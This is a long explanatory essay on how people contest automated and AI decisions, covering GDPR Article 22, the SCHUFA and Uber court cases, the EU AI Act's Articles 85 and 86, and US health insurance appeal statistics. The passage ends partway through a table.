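# Channels for challenging the behaviour of deployed AI systems, and what they change

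## What it means to challenge a deployed AI system

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to score borrowers, screen job applicants, moderate posts, select benefit claims for fraud checks and answer questions in chat. People who object to a system's behaviour can appeal a decision, complain to a regulator, sue, rate an answer, report a flaw, campaign in public or, if they work for the company, blow the whistle. Each of these is a channel, meaning a route by which an objection reaches someone able to act on it. That person may work for the developer, which builds the system, or for the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is only a deployer, while OpenAI is both the developer and a deployer of ChatGPT.

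A woman in the United Kingdom applies for a loan online, and the lender's software refuses her within seconds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes her options in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view, ask for a person to step in, and challenge the result. If the lender's response does not satisfy her, she can complain to the lender and then to the ICO. She can also go to court.

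A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can press the thumbs-down button, ask again, write to customer support, post a screenshot or switch to another product. Usually nobody has to reply. The UK rights cover decisions that affect a person's legal rights or something equally important, which a bad answer seldom does. The person has a stronger position if they lost money because of the answer. An Air Canada customer won compensation over a chatbot's misleading statements, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

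The applicant is far better off than the chatbot user in her own case. If she wins, she gets her loan, but the lender's model may go on scoring other applicants exactly as before. The chatbot user gets no ruling, but his rating may help change the model for everybody if the developer trains on it along with thousands of others.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real challenges, uses the word contestation only for objections that make an explicit demand of an identifiable developer, deployer or authority. By this definition the loan applicant is contesting, while the man pressing thumbs-down is using a channel without contesting, because he demands nothing of anyone in particular. The definition also excludes consultation before launch, because a city that invites residents to a workshop on a planned camera system is asking for input and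 has not yet done anything for them to overturn. Evasion is excluded too. A jobseeker who stuffs a CV with keywords to get past a screening tool may succeed, but the employer never learns of the objection and has nothing to answer.

Some scholars use a broader definition that includes challenges made before a system is deployed. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes the work of Marco Almada, who wants people to be able to contest the assumptions and design choices at every stage of development. That would catch some faults earlier, but challenges made before launch have to rely on predictions of how the system will behave.

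### What a working channel needs

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses submissions to an Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics and reconstructs the process that respondents had in mind. A person receives a decision, learns that they can contest it, gets an explanation, finds a way to ask for a review, and receives a new decision. Each step depends on the one before, so even a generous appeals process is of little use to people who do not know that software was used to make a decision about them.

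Many people do not know that a decision about them was automated, and sometimes the deployer does not know either. More than 30 employers agreed to discuss their hiring tools with the ICO for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. Most described the software as decision support, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026), but the evidence showed that many tools made decisions without meaningful human involvement. An employer that does not think it automates decisions has no reason to tell candidates how to challenge one. The problem may well be worse among employers that did not volunteer.

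The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers from the low figure that many systems keep some human involvement. The hiring evidence suggests that some of those humans do very little, which is a reason to trust the official figures less. In the European Union, deployers of high-risk AI will have to tell people when they use it on them, but a 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules for areas such as employment and essential services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

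A person who knows about the decision also needs standing, which means that the channel accepts objections from people in her position. A refused applicant normally has standing, but she can hardly detect discrimination from a single refusal, because that requires comparing many applicants. Several of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues read therefore proposed allowing class actions and letting organisations object on someone's behalf. In one submission, the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, proposed including people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

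Someone then has to review the case. European guidance, which the ICO quotes in a blog post, calls for a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". A reviewer with authority but no information can do little, and the objector needs information too. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose lender cites insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She has reasons but cannot check the data behind them, test whether different inputs would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart proposes a right to have the system run again on modified inputs, which would give the applicant evidence without exposing the model's internals.

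What evidence should persuade the reviewer? Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start by separating contestation from recourse. Recourse accepts that the refusal was right and looks for what the applicant could change, such as paying off another loan. Contestation starts from the claim that the refusal was wrong. They argue that the standard techniques for explaining a model can at best show that it errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of her case, which is weak ground for overturning her own result. They would accept

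- incorrect data about her, where the correct data would change the decision;
- disagreement about her case between models that are equally well supported; or
- further facts about her that the system ignored and that would overrule its prediction.

Their framework also distinguishes two senses in which a decision can be wrong. Suppose a lender, who cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment exceeds 80%. If an applicant's probability, correctly calculated from accurate data, is 70%, refusing her is *epistemically* correct because it follows from the lender's rule. It is still *normatively* incorrect if she would have repaid. A reviewer who checks only the data and the calculation will uphold the refusal.

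A successful challenge also has to produce a remedy, which can be a new decision, compensation, or a reversal of the effects. In Stewart's example, a challenge fails at this stage because a credit bureau admits an error but does not update the record.

### From single objections to the design

Everything described so far could work perfectly without changing the system itself. Design researchers who study "contestable AI" have tried to address this problem. Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology define it as AI that stays open to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, with a procedure that connects the people subject to decisions with the people in control. Their framework includes explanations, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny, along with development practices such as monitoring after launch. The framework had not yet been validated when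 they took it to Amsterdam.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) examines cars in Amsterdam that scan number plates to find unpaid parking. The existing system works rather well as a channel for individuals. A human inspector looks at four photos before a fine goes out, and the driver then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photos. The researchers made a video of an imagined car whose operators also improve the system in response to objections, and used it in interviews with 17 civil servants who work with AI.

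The interviewees said the city's complaint and appeal procedures in general are costly and stressful for citizens, who also struggle to know which department to approach. They added that when a report does reach the city, its fragmented departments often fail to act on it adequately. One remarked that after the same complaint from ten citizens, "there might be something wrong". The researchers used these accounts to build a model with five loops. In three of them, citizens contest an individual decision, the development of a system, or the policy behind it. The other two report patterns across all appeals to the developers and the policy-makers. The city had put most of its effort into individual appeals and participation in development. These are the views of 17 officials in one city, so they can't show how often complaints get lost elsewhere, but they do point to one gap, which is that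 officials can process every appeal properly without anyone being responsible for counting them.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, build the same concern into their definition, under which a successful challenge either corrects the decision or adapts the system. They warn that systemic harms may go unaddressed unless someone aggregates individual grievances.

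### Ways to change a deployed system

If an objection reaches someone who agrees with it, the quickest thing to change in a chatbot is usually the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer or deployer places ahead of every conversation. Editing it can take minutes, but the model stays the same, so the old behaviour may resurface in conversations the instructions do not cover. Another option is a filter, separate software that blocks some requests or answers, inevitably including some harmless ones.

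Retraining is a deeper change because it alters the model's internal parameters. Developers often do it with a reward signal, a score that makes the model more likely to produce some responses than others. Retraining takes longer and can change behaviour that nobody complained about. A rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. This is fast if the developer has kept that version available, but it also brings back the earlier version's faults.

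A company can also restrict who uses a model, or for what, without changing the model itself, as Character.AI did when it limited minors' access to its chatbots. Or it can withdraw the system, as the US National Eating Disorders Association did with its wellness chatbot after a user complained, though one of the association's executives had at first accused the user of making the complaint up. The deployer of scoring software can similarly correct the input data, drop a variable, move the approval threshold or require a person to sign off each refusal.

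A deployer that rents a model can usually rewrite its own prompt, add a filter or stop using the product, but it generally cannot retrain the model or decide which old versions remain available. Contracts can also delay changes. Amsterdam's tenders typically run for three years, and civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that the city has to wait for the next tender before imposing a new requirement, such as more transparency, on a supplier.

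An objection can have effects at three levels. An individual remedy corrects the decision or compensates the person who objected. A system change repairs, retrains, restricts, rolls back or withdraws the system, which affects everyone subject to it. A rule change is a new law, policy or company procedure that outlasts the system. One example is the Take It Down Act, a US federal law against deepfake abuse that followed a long campaign by survivors and public-interest groups.

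Success at one level does not bring success at the others. Character.AI changed its system by restricting minors' access before any of the families' individual lawsuits against it had ended. System changes can also be short-lived, since an organisation may abandon one tool and later adopt a similar one, as Pi and colleagues point out. A rule can prevent this if it is enforced.

### What appeal figures can and cannot measure

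A channel's uptake rate is the share of people entitled to use it who do. Its reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers overturn. The reversal rate can differ greatly from the system's error rate, so a high reversal rate does not necessarily mean that the system makes errors at a similar rate.

Suppose a lender makes D adverse decisions. Applicants challenge a share a of them, and reviewers reverse a share r of those. Assume for the moment that the reviewers are always right, both when they reverse and when they uphold. They have then found a·r·D wrongful decisions. Nobody has looked again at the other (1 − a)·D, which could all be rightful or all wrongful. The number of wrongful decisions, W, therefore lies in this range:

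a·r·D ≤ W ≤ a·r·D + (1 − a)·D

With 100 refusals, 12 appeals and 10 reversals, the uptake rate is 12% and the reversal rate is 83%. At least 10 refusals were wrongful, and as many as 98 were if all 88 unchallenged refusals were wrongful too. A critic who says that 83% of the refusals were wrong is assuming that the 88 people who did not appeal had cases about as strong as the 12 who did, while a lender who says that only 10% were wrong is assuming that all 88 refusals were justified. In practice, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but lack of time, money or confidence stops others whose cases are just as good.

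The width of the range depends only on how many people appeal. If 60 people had appealed and 30 had won, the range would run from 30 to 70, which is still wide but much more informative. Reviewing a random sample of the unchallenged refusals would also narrow the range and take less work. If the same reviewers looked at 22 of the 88 and found 4 wrongful, the best estimate would be 16 among the 88, or 26 overall with the 10 successful appeals. The margin of error would be wide because the sample is small.

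Reviewers also make mistakes, which widens the range further. If both failed appeals should have succeeded, the maximum rises to 100. If reviewers reversed some refusals out of goodwill, or because fighting the appeal cost more than giving in, the minimum drops below 10. Some reversals also rest on documents that the applicant supplied only on appeal, so the original decision may have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

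Chatbot users have even less to work with. A developer can count thumbs-down ratings but can't calculate a reversal rate without a reviewer's ruling on each answer.

### When a change follows a complaint

Companies update their products all the time, so some changes will follow complaints by coincidence, as when the developer had already scheduled the fix. A company may also face pressure through several channels at once. Character.AI faced lawsuits, press scrutiny and regulatory pressure before it restricted minors' access, and the sequence of events alone cannot establish which of these contributed to the decision, or whether any one would have been enough.

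Comparing many cases is of limited help. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Claimants who obtained at least partial evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns against reading this difference as causal, and the way the study selected and coded cases supports this warning. Regulators' enforcement actions entered the sample as consent decrees, formal findings or settlements above $50,000, all of which count as wins. In borderline cases, Stewart coded claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage anyway. The figures cannot show how the claimants without evidence would have fared with it.

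Better evidence of cause would start with running the same test cases before and after the complaint to establish that the behaviour changed. Dated internal records could then show whether the developer had planned the change before the complaint arrived, and what reason staff gave. A court order that names a specific change is also strong evidence, provided someone checks that the company carried it out. Without such records or an order, researchers can check whether similar products that drew no complaints changed over the same period.

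An experiment would be even more convincing. A developer with more flaw reports than it can handle could investigate a random half immediately and the rest three months later, then compare how many of the reported behaviours in each half had disappeared by the end of the delay. It could only do this with minor flaws, since dangerous ones shouldn't be left in place to create a control group.

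## The legal right to contest an automated decision: credit scores and drivers' accounts

The British loan applicant's right to challenge her refusal originated in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Most of what courts have decided about the right comes from disputes over credit scores and over ride-hailing drivers who lost their accounts.

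### What Article 22 requires

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the article as applying only when three conditions are met. There must be a decision about a person. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability or performance at work). And it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similarly significant degree. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

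A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and protects the people subject to it. Article 22 is phrased as a right, but the CJEU read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This helps people who never learn that software decided their case, at least if a regulator investigates.

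Where an exception applies, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and get someone at the company to step in. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

The article does not specify what evidence should change the reviewer's mind, so a lender can review the file, refuse again and still comply. It also does not specify whether the decision stands during the review. Elsewhere, the GDPR gives companies a month, extendable in complex cases, to tell people what they have done about a request.

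The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies the easiest way to avoid it. Regulators have long held that the article still applies when a person is involved but lacks the training or authority to depart from the software's result. But Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) point out in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, that the common view was that Article 22 did not apply once somebody examined each case individually, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much.

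### When a credit score is itself a decision

In July 2018 a German woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. The bank obtained a score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, which compares people with others who have similar characteristics to estimate how likely they are to repay. Her score was 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

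She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

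If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation but generally could not give one, because it did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have to explain it. The CJEU therefore held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

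German courts have since disagreed about who must prove whether a lender relied on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews the case law up to mid-2025. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the lender had relied on the score, because banks pay for it and SCHUFA is central to the credit market, and required SCHUFA to prove otherwise. It awarded the claimant €3,000. The court in Bamberg awarded €1,000 and barred SCHUFA from producing that claimant's score by exclusively automated means. SCHUFA said it would appeal. The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the particular refusal, and claimants who could not supply it lost.

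This is hard for applicants to show, since only the bank knows how much weight it gave the score. A claimant who fails to show it can also be denied an explanation. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria dismissed a claim, ruling that without an automated decision SCHUFA did not have to explain its logic (LG München II, 2025). The court also accepted SCHUFA's plea of trade secrecy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice seemed inclined to agree on the first point at a hearing in June 2026, Ad-hoc News (2026) reported. The judges' preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision, and that the full right to information depends on there being one. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October 2026.

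The original applicant won in Wiesbaden in late 2025, more than seven years after her complaint, though the ruling was subject to appeal. The court ordered the Hesse commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but left the choice of measure to the commissioner, according to a summary by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA has to identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence on her score, and explain how changes in them would have altered it. It can keep its formulas secret. The order should get her a better explanation of why a bank refused her €5,000.

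SCHUFA is also changing its scoring. In April 2025 it announced a new score that uses twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with points that consumers can add up themselves. Ad-hoc News reports that the new score will fully replace the old standard at the end of 2028. This would change the system itself and affect far more people than the lawsuits did. The announcement came sixteen months after the CJEU's judgment, which may plausibly have influenced it, but SCHUFA was also facing criticism from privacy groups, and the German government had been preparing a new law on scoring. The dates alone don't show how much each of these mattered. The planned score also influenced the Wiesbaden judges, who saw no convincing reason to keep the old score secret once SCHUFA had promised to be open about the new one.

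### What the company has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU considered what that means in practice in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused the customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was nevertheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog.

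An Austrian court had already ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to give her meaningful information. When she tried to enforce the decision, the enforcing court did not know what the company had to hand over, so it referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to make sense of it. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

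This comes close to Stewart's proposal of running the system again on modified inputs, although here the company chooses which variations to report. It is most useful against factual mistakes. If an applicant is told she was rejected for two missed payments but has never missed one, she has a strong case. If she did miss them, she learns only what to do better next time.

Companies had often refused to share information by invoking trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

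Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services to make its members aware of the ruling. The authority was also handling a complaint that the privacy organisation noyb had filed in August 2024 for a person who objected to automated decision-making by the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The Datenschutzbehörde's decision (2025) covers the ban on automated decisions, the duty to inform people and the right of access. According to PPC Land, the authority found the automated scoring unlawful in September 2025. A month earlier, a federal court had ordered KSV1870 to explain the procedure it actually used.

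The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, supplements Article 22 with a more specific right for loans. When a credit check involves automated processing, consumers can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review. They do not have to show that the decision was solely automated, as they would under Article 22. The directive does not cover people refused a phone contract or a flat because of the same credit score.

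### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam because it runs its European business from there. The App Drivers and Couriers Union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, which helps platform workers obtain their data. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, and argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Others wanted to see the data Uber held on them and to know how it allocated rides and set fares. A parallel case concerned Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in the UK.

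In March 2021 the district court ruled against the drivers on most points, accepting Uber's claim that a team of specialists in Kraków had examined the suspected fraud before anyone's account was closed. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of that ruling. It found that Uber had not shown what qualifications the team had or how its members reached their conclusions, and it regarded their involvement as little more than symbolic. A company that claims human involvement therefore has to show what the humans did.

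The appeal court also applied Article 22 to decisions that involve no letter of refusal, including how rides were allocated, how fares were set and, in Ola's case, the use of a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. Each of these decisions may cost a driver very little, but together they determine what he earns.

The drivers won mostly information. The court ordered the companies to disclose data and explain their automated decisions, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding the explanations. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because its explanations to deactivated drivers still did not fully comply.

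Neither company had to redesign its fraud detection or the way it allocated work. Uber may have changed its procedures to avoid losing again, but an explanation given to a handful of drivers cannot show whether it did. Finding out would require a before-and-after comparison, like the one described earlier, of deactivations across the whole workforce.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than the judgments. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. If a platform's own checks find that individual decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent a repetition, which can include modifying or abandoning the automated system. Article 22 contains no duty to prevent a system from repeating an error. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write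 the directive into national law, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. The appeal rulings did not prompt the directive, since the European Commission had proposed it in December 2021, more than a year before them.

### Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, is mainly product safety law. Most of its duties concern how developers build and document a system. During drafting, there was disagreement over whether it should also give rights to the people affected by these systems. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the European Parliament added a right to an explanation in June 2023. The Commission's draft had no equivalent.

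Article 86 provides that right for decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The listed uses include credit scoring, hiring, exam monitoring, public benefits, and the pricing of health and life insurance. Article 86 excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, although Annex III lists them too. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in the process and of the main elements of the decision.

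Article 86 is wider than Article 22 in that it applies even if a person took the decision, provided the system's output was a large enough part of the basis for it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that any use that could materially influence the result is enough, although the preamble refers to decisions based predominantly on the output. If a recruiter picks from the top of a system's ranking, the employer would probably owe rejected candidates an explanation under Article 86, whereas under the GDPR the recruiter's involvement might defeat the claim. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the explanation, and it doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

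Articles 85 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, though it is harder to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law published on 24 July 2026, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The consolidated text, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and none of its exceptions mentions either article.

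But Article 86 covers only *high-risk* systems, and Article 6, which classes Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III and does not take effect for them until 2 December 2027. A scoring system in use today may therefore not yet be high-risk, in which case Article 86 does not cover it. Even if it already counts as high-risk because Article 86 refers to the Annex III list, which already exists, it falls under the exemption for existing systems in Article 111. Under that article, the act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if the design changes significantly after that date.

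On this reading, Article 86 gives nobody an enforceable right to an explanation before 2 December 2027. After that it would apply to new systems and substantially redesigned ones, but a lender could keep an old model unchanged and owe no explanation under the act. Public authorities have to bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could arguably be read more generously to claimants, since it seems designed to spare manufacturers from rebuilding finished products, and explaining a decision requires no rebuilding. But the wording of Article 111 doesn't make that distinction, and a claimant who relied on Article 86 today would be taking a considerable risk. The GDPR rights continue to apply throughout.

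Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. The complainant need not be personally affected, so a consumer group could complain about a pattern that no single applicant can see. However, the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A GDPR complainant can go to court if the regulator rejects or ignores her complaint, as the SCHUFA applicant did. The AI Act provides no equivalent right, and Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether Article 85 should be called a remedy.

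Some countries may also have no authority to complain to. The authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but most member states were not on track to have authorities in place by then, according to a law firm's blog post, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of their contact points: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Until the high-risk rules start, complaints can concern matters such as banned practices and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. The European consumer federation BEUC had opposed the delay, arguing in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that it weakened consumer protection.

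### The UK, California and Colorado

Other legislators have drawn the boundary in different places.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing for her own view, a way to contest | Applies since 2018; amendments under negotiation |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No meaningful human involvement, with significant effects | The same, plus information about the decision | Applies since February 2026 |
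| California: privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | An opt-out or, often, a human appeal instead; an explanation on request | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: AI Act of 2024, as enacted | AI is a substantial factor in the decision | Reasons, correction of data, an appeal | Start postponed to 30 June 2026 to allow revision |

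The UK act reversed the European rule. British companies used to need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. Now they can generally do so on any ordinary legal ground, including their own legitimate interests, as long as they provide the safeguards. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data. People therefore rely more on contesting decisions afterwards, which is a problem where companies, like some of the employers in the ICO's hiring review, do not realise that they are automating decisions.

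In California, people can opt out of automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Employers are also exempt when they use a tool to hire, allocate work or set pay, provided the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A Californian driver might therefore be unable to opt out of automated fares, but could still opt out of or appeal an automated dismissal.

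Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, went furthest. It applied even when a human made the final decision, and it entitled the person affected to learn how the system had contributed, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the law in August 2025 because they wanted to revise it, so the 2024 version may not reflect what Coloradans can demand now.

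In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal is in a separate package from the AI Act amendments. In its article *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security company usd expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

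### How many people use the right

SCHUFA answers about 320,000 credit enquiries a day and holds data on 67.9 million people, according to PPC Land. Calculating an uptake rate would require the number of those enquiries that ended in an automated refusal and the number of refused people who asked for a review. A reversal rate would also require the outcomes of those reviews. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments contain none of these numbers, and the GDPR doesn't oblige companies to publish them. Regulators must issue annual reports but need not count Article 22 complaints separately.

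The available figures come from individual disputes. After more than 170 French drivers complained about how Uber handled their data, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €10 million in January 2024, partly because it had made it needlessly complicated for drivers to request access to their data. These drivers had joined an organised complaint about access and transparency, so the figure doesn't show how many drivers challenged a deactivation or how many got their accounts back.

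Court cases are a poor substitute, because people who sue are unusual. The SCHUFA applicant pursued the case for seven years over a modest loan, and the Amsterdam drivers had a union's support. Many refused applicants presumably try another lender instead of suing. A company could also be quietly reversing thousands of decisions after phone calls, and these reversals would not appear in court records.

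### Individual rights or system-wide rules

One argument for an individual right is that being able to challenge a serious decision is a basic part of the rule of law, and it is hard to see why people should lose that ability because a bank or platform used software. A practical argument is that the person affected often has information that the system lacks, for instance that a debt in her file belongs to somebody with the same name. Being heard also matters to people even when their challenge fails.

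American proposals have mostly favoured impact assessments and audits of whole systems over an individual right to contest decisions. As the cases above show, an individual right puts the work on people who have just been refused a loan or lost a job, and it helps those with time and money more than others. Discrimination often shows only in statistics across many decisions. A human reviewer who defers to the machine delays the outcome without making it more accurate. If a regulator finds a faulty variable in a credit model and has it removed, the change also helps people who would never have complained.

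Still, even a good model makes mistakes. One that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants might pass any reasonable audit, but a lender with 100,000 applicants would turn away 2,000 people it should have accepted, and the audit would give them no remedy. System-wide rules also help nobody until they apply and a regulator is ready to enforce them. The EU's high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring start only in December 2027, and in the summer of 2026 several member states had still not appointed the authorities that will enforce them. In the meantime, individuals obtained the rulings on credit scoring by exercising a right they already had. One applicant's complaint had effects beyond that person's own case, because it led to a court ruling on how Article 22 applies to credit agencies throughout the EU.

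The GDPR combines both approaches, and the stronger criticism of Article 22 may be that it barely specifies the right to contest. American law on credit card bills is more detailed. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. The company cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, and it forfeits up to $50 of that amount if it breaks the procedure, even if the charge was correct. Under Article 22, a refused applicant waits without her loan, and the lender faces no penalty for delay unless a regulator or a court intervenes.

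## Appeals against health insurance denials made with algorithms in the United States

US regulators collect appeal figures for several kinds of health insurance, which are missing for Article 22. The fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private companies to insure people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. By 2024, 33 million people had enrolled in Medicare Advantage.

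Almost all of these people need prior authorisation for expensive care such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, which means the insurer has to agree that the care is medically necessary before it will pay. Some insurers use AI to help review the requests.

If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. An insurer that stands by its refusal must pass the case to an independent reviewer working for Medicare. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. If the insurer decides to stop paying for a patient who is already in a nursing facility, the patient appeals directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews such decisions for Medicare. The patient can ask it to reconsider before going to a judge.

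### How often people appeal and win

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of the total, in full or in part, according to an analysis of their data by the health policy organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

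These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. Insurers do not report whether software contributed to a decision or what type of care they refused, so nobody can use the data to compare AI-assisted denials with other denials.

The formula used earlier for loan refusals gives between 380,000 and about 4 million wrongful denials in 2024, or 9% to 98% of the total. The minimum could be lower because, as KFF points out, some original requests may have lacked documents that the insurer needed.

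A random sample gives a much better estimate of the share of denials that were wrong. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests in 2024. The sample is small, and practices may have changed since 2019, but it suggests that the true share is much closer to the bottom of the range than people might assume from the 81% reversal rate.

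Insurers are also hard to compare by denial rate because some receive more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share of any large insurer, while Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene, which had both many requests and a high denial rate, issued about 36 per 100 members and overturned 95.5% of the denials that members appealed.

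People under 65 without insurance through an employer can buy coverage on public marketplaces, mostly through the federal website HealthCare.gov. The data on these plans cover bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 19% of claims from providers in their networks, or about 85 million. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Only 5,881 appeals, or slightly more, went on to an outside reviewer.

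| Insurance | Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Possible share of wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare, before treatment, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
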